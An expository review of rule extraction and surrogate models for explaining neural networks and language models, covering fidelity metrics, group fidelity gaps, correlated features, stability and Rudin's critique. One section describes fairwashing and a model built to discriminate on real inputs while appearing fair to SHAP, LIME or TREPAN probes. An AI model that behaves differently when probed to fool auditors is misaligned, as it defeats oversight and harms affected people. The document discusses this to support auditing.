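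These results measure reward, which can differ greatly from fidelity. Bastani and colleagues give an example that amounts to a corridor with a prize towards each end. The best policy goes left and turns at one junction to reach the left prize, which is slightly larger. A policy of always moving left matches the best policy everywhere except at that junction, but it misses the prize and earns nothing. A policy of always moving right earns nearly as much as the best policy, even though the two disagree at almost every step.

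VIPER's main purpose is to produce a policy that a computer can check. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in test games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The network didn't fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues added one test to the top of the tree and then proved that the new tree never loses. The proof is useful if the tree replaces the network, but it doesn't apply to the network.

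*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through these trees when they are deep, even though a computer can list the rules behind any action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

### Rules for language models

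A language model accepts almost any text, so researchers extract rules for one narrow task at a time. Ozaki and colleagues applied TREPAC, their tree extractor with a fidelity guarantee, to four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words. Each query was a sentence with a gap for the pronoun and then a period of birth, a place and an occupation, and the class was the model's choice of "he" or "she". The tree's 22 features were the possible entries in this template, such as "nurse" or "Africa", which avoided the problem of sparse words.

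They used 277 queries for a tree with three tests. If such a tree disagrees with the model on at most ten of these queries, its fidelity on the template is at least 80%, with 90% confidence. Occupation mattered most, and half of the common rules they list link "nurse" to "she".

The template can produce only 360 sentences, so submitting them all would have given exact fidelity. Some of the larger trees in the study required more queries than that. The guarantee would be more useful for a longer template, because each added blank multiplies the number of sentences, but the required number of queries grows much more slowly.

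*J-Miner* (2026) describes a method that fits compact rules to the predictions of large language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Average fidelity over six two-class tasks was 76.7% with one variable and 88.8% with 16. The rules use variables from inside the model, so someone who can only submit texts couldn't extract them. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) proposes fitting simpler models to a language model's medical predictions, one hypothesis at a time, to measure possible biases.

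A language model can also write a rule in plain words, but the rule is only a guess until someone tests it on new inputs. In *Pando* (2026), GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the studied model's answers and writes a decision rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs, and the researchers score its predictions. A model's own account of its reasons hasn't passed any such test. The score also depends partly on how GPT-4.1 interprets the wording, whereas a decision tree gives the same answer whoever applies it.

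## Does high fidelity mean that the rules explain the network?

People read extracted rules to learn how a network decides, and they usually assume that rules that give nearly the same answers as the network will show this. According to *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a reader can interpret a surrogate in place of the black box if the two are similar enough. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* goes further and treats a good approximation as reflecting the model's computation.

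Fidelity alone can't support this, because it doesn't show where the mismatches are, or whether the rules and the network use the same features.

### When the network nearly always gives the same answer

If a network predicts "no" 95% of the time, a rule that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 95%. The single rule that RxREN extracted for credit card default also always predicted the same class.

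One remedy is to measure fidelity separately for each of the network's answers. The constant rule then scores 100% on "no" and 0% on "yes". Another is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the fidelity, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the rules gave each answer as often as they do, but to randomly chosen inputs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

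Suppose the network answers "yes" to 50 of 1,000 inputs. Three sets of rules might score as follows:

| Rules | Fidelity | Fidelity on "yes" | Fidelity on "no" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| "Yes" to 50 inputs, 30 of them correctly | 96% | 60% | 97.9% | 0.58 |
| "Yes" to 90 inputs, including all of the network's 50 | 96% | 100% | 95.8% | 0.69 |

Kappa distinguishes the constant rule from the other two rule sets, but only the per-class figures show that the second set misses 40% of the network's "yes" answers and the third misses none.

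Numerical outputs have a similar problem. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3-8B's scores accounted for 66% of the variation in GPT-4o's. Among questions with the same correct answer, the figure fell to 42% for one answer and 35% for the other. Much of the overall agreement came from both models distinguishing questions whose correct answer was yes from those whose correct answer was no.

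*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports that surrogates with high fidelity to a network can miss what makes it better than simpler models. If a straight-line trend accounts for 95% of the variation in a network's output, a linear surrogate has a fidelity of 0.95, but the remaining 5% may include the network's whole advantage. In several of Eshbaugh's tests, such surrogates predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

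### Disagreements that fall on one group

Disagreements between the rules and the network can also cluster. In the *NN2Rules* experiments, a tree trained on relabelled data usually matched the network less well on inputs the network got wrong, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

The rules' disagreements with the network can also be concentrated in one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, fitted small decision trees to neural networks trained on four data sets. One network predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Among five racial groups, the lowest fidelity was 11.5 percentage points below the tree's overall fidelity. On the other three data sets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the gap was only about one point. Giving every group the same number of training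 examples didn't reliably reduce the gaps.

The tree's shortfall was 3.7 points when the law-school model was a logistic regression. This fits the finding in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) that such disparities are more likely when the explained model is complex and non-linear.

Overall fidelity can be high even when the rules often disagree with the network about a small group. Suppose a lender's network approves 540 of 900 men and 40 of 100 women, or 60% and 40%. The extracted rules make the same decisions, except that they also approve 20 women the network rejected. Their fidelity is 98%, but they approve 60% of each group, so they don't show the network's bias. Measuring fidelity by group would reveal the problem, because it is only 80% for women.

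Equal fidelity for both groups isn't enough either. Suppose other rules refuse 90 men whom the network approves, and approve 10 women whom it refuses. Fidelity is then 90% for both men and women, but the rules approve half of each group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the approval gap changes by the difference between the two groups' average errors, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1. Here the averages are −10 points for men and +10 for women, so the network's 20-point gap disappears.

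An auditor who knows each applicant's sex can avoid this mistake by comparing the network's approval rates for men and women, which requires one query per applicant and no extracted rules.

Overall agreement with a network is also not enough to answer some other questions about it. *ShapShift* (2026) examines why a network's average prediction was 0.083 higher for people whose family history put them at high risk of diabetes than for those whose family history put them at low risk. An ordinary surrogate tree with ten leaves left 73% of the difference unexplained, while a tree of the same size grown to explain the difference left 8.1% unexplained.

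### The same answers from different features

Rules can match all of a network's outputs and still use the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The network outputs "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0, and the rule outputs "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs are identical for every input that occurs, so fidelity is perfect, although the network ignores x₁. If the law forbids lenders to use x₂ but permits x₁, someone reading the rule would not see the violation.

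The features don't have to be identical. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero and have a correlation of ρ, then

fidelity = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

When the correlation between the two features is 0.99, fidelity is 95.5%. If the network later receives inputs in which the features are unrelated, fidelity falls to 50%, which is chance level. High fidelity on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence of high fidelity on unusual ones.

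One query can answer the question in this example. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the network outputs "yes" and the rule outputs "no". No such input occurs in the data, but TREPAN would generate many like it because it samples each feature separately. These impossible inputs make TREPAN's trees needlessly large, but they can also show which feature the network uses.

Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, follow Messalas and colleagues in distinguishing two kinds of fidelity. External fidelity, which the scores in earlier sections measure, is agreement between the two models' answers. Internal fidelity is agreement between the ways the models reach those answers. A common test ranks the features by importance in each model and compares the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of features in the same order in both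 rankings minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs.

For example, suppose the network's ranking is income, debt, age, and the rules' ranking is income, age, debt. Two of the three pairs are in the same order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, external fidelity is 100%, but the only pair is reversed, so τ is −1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists two alternatives: counting how many of the most important features the models share, or comparing the changes to an input that would alter each model's answer.

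This problem also arises outside constructed examples. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that different types of surrogate can be equally accurate while relying on completely different features. Chlenski and colleagues compared pairs of language models by removing one sentence at a time from each prompt and recording how much each model's score changed. The median agreement (r²) was 0.718 for the scores themselves but 0.451 for the changes. These surrogates were other language models rather than extracted rules, and the difference narrowed or even reversed when both models answered correctly.

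An explanation can also rely on a feature that the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS could be using in a non-linear way.

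### Rules chosen to mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether misleading rules affect people's trust. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored two features that law students considered relevant: earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. They then extracted three sets of rules from it and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model or one set of rules:

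| What the student saw | Race and gender | The two relevant features | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is very large. Fidelity can't explain the effect, because it was almost the same for all three sets of rules. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Of six other participants who could explore several explanations interactively, including one organised by race and gender, only one trusted the model.

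Fairwashing is the deliberate use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains that many surrogates can have similar fidelity but differ in how fair they look, so a company can search for one that is faithful and also looks fair. An auditor can check how much apparent fairness varies among equally faithful surrogates, or compare fidelity between groups. Neither check can completely rule out fairwashing, and some differences in fidelity between groups are inevitable when a surrogate is imperfect.

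A dishonest company could also build a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on artificial ones. SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for scoring features, query a model on artificially altered inputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that both tools consistently describe such a model as fair. TREPAN would be vulnerable to the same trick if the model could distinguish TREPAN's artificial inputs from real ones.

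*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats this kind of attack to test AXE, a measure of explanation quality. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones, but the experiment doesn't show how AXE would perform on a model designed to defeat it.

### Would a second extraction give the same rules?

When several sets of rules are equally faithful, which one the reader gets may depend on chance. In the stability experiment in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, pairs of trees extracted from the same diabetes model differed at about a third of their nodes, even with 20,000 samples per split. Born-again trees, which get few new inputs at their deeper nodes, differed at about three quarters of their nodes.

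The experiment counts two tests as the same only if they have the same feature and threshold at the same position. Suppose a network approves everyone with both a high income and a clean record. One tree might test income first and another the record. The trees agree on every applicant, even though none of their tests match by position. Low stability therefore doesn't always mean that the trees describe the network differently. But a reader who assumes the first test is the most important will draw a different conclusion from each tree.

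*Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that a distilled tree may reflect the particular data used to build it more than the model it describes. Its method generates enough data at each split that a repeat with new data would very probably choose the same test. This takes many samples when two tests are nearly tied, because halving the difference between them generally requires about four times as many samples to tell them apart.

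Some of the variation comes from software. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that common CART programs consider a random subset of features at each split, so two runs on the same data can give different trees. They fixed the random seed, which makes the tree repeatable, but the choice between nearly equal tests is still just as arbitrary.

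An extraction method can produce the same tree on every run and still be wrong about which inputs the network uses. A program that breaks ties by choosing the first column will always pick x₁ in Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, although the network uses x₂.

### Can people understand the rules?

Freitas discusses the drawbacks of judging comprehensibility by size alone. For example, a loan officer would find "refuse if income is above 50,000" much harder to make sense of than "refuse if income is below 50,000", although the two rules are the same length.

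Freitas also discusses making models easier to understand and accept through monotonicity constraints, which allow a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. These constraints could be harmful in an audit, because if a network refuses people for having high incomes, rules with such a constraint would hide the fault.

Studies of readers support some of these doubts about size. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues cite several surveys in which simple measures of size were poor indicators of how comprehensible decision trees were. But Cicalese, Laber and Molinaro, in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, say recent studies confirm that interpretability depends critically on properties such as size and depth. They propose counting the different features needed to explain each case. Under this measure, a path that tests age four times is simpler than one that tests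 four different features.

The format matters as well. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, summarise several user studies:

- Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules. People performed best with tables.
- In another study, people who had to find the conditions for a particular action did better with structured if-then-else text than with trees or tables.
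- In a study of investment strategies, trees supported people's decisions better than a hierarchical table did.
- Lining up the conditions on each feature made reading much more efficient but hardly changed accuracy.

The best format therefore seems to depend on the task. Fidelity can't reflect these differences, because a tree rewritten as a table can still give the same answers.

### Should anyone explain a black box at all?

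Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining a black box. An explanation that always agreed with the original model would make that model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who doesn't know which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

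The first part of this argument is strongest for someone who has only the rules. An auditor with access to the network can submit any case and check whether the rules give the same answer. But the rules can match the network's answer for the wrong reason, as in the example with x₁ and x₂.

The second part assumes that perfect rules would be readable, but *NN2Rules* needed 12,802 rules to reproduce a small network exactly, and few people would call such a rule set interpretable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that must give the same answer as the original on every input in a chosen domain. If the domain included inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, this requirement would rule out the misleading rule. How hard the requirement is to enforce depends strongly on the types of model involved.

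Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. For structured data with meaningful features, Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If people enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

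Craven's results seem to contradict this, since the networks clearly beat C4.5's trees on heart disease. But Craven chose problems on which networks did better, and C4.5 is an old method. A recent comparison supports Rudin. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained several kinds of model on data from a large stroke trial. Given one patient who died within six months and one who survived, a logistic regression ranked their risks correctly 79.4% of the time, compared with 78.9% for a neural network.

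The main reply to Rudin is that auditors rarely choose the model they audit. A regulator, a hospital buying software or a defendant's lawyer has to deal with a model someone else built. Rudin recognises part of this problem, noting that companies profit from keeping models secret and that only policy seems likely to change this. Until then, the model's answers to queries may be the only evidence available.

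Extracted rules can be useful to auditors who treat them as suggestions to check. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, the tree extracted from a diabetes model predicted a low risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor might have helped them reduce their risk. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the model and the data. They also found that similar patients with no earlier visits had a higher risk of diabetes than those with an earlier visit. None of these diagnoses were among the model's 40 most influential features, so a simple ranking of features would have missed the problem.

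Liu and Yang tested this kind of audit by planting one flaw in each of 24 models: a group whose risk was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. They mixed these with eight unaltered models and asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to audit each one three times using only queries. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

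The auditor also wrote a surrogate for each model. On average, the surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, but they had a median of 128 terms, far too many for most people to follow. Access to the weights made little difference. For the two unaltered neural networks, the surrogates accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% with queries alone.

The many false alarms were a more serious weakness. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small jumps, though 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor would therefore need to run more queries to confirm each report.

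Liu and Yang also tested whether unexpected relationships in the unaltered models were true of patients. Of the 601 relationships the language model listed, only 11% held up among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. A description can match a model closely and still repeat patterns the model learned from noise.
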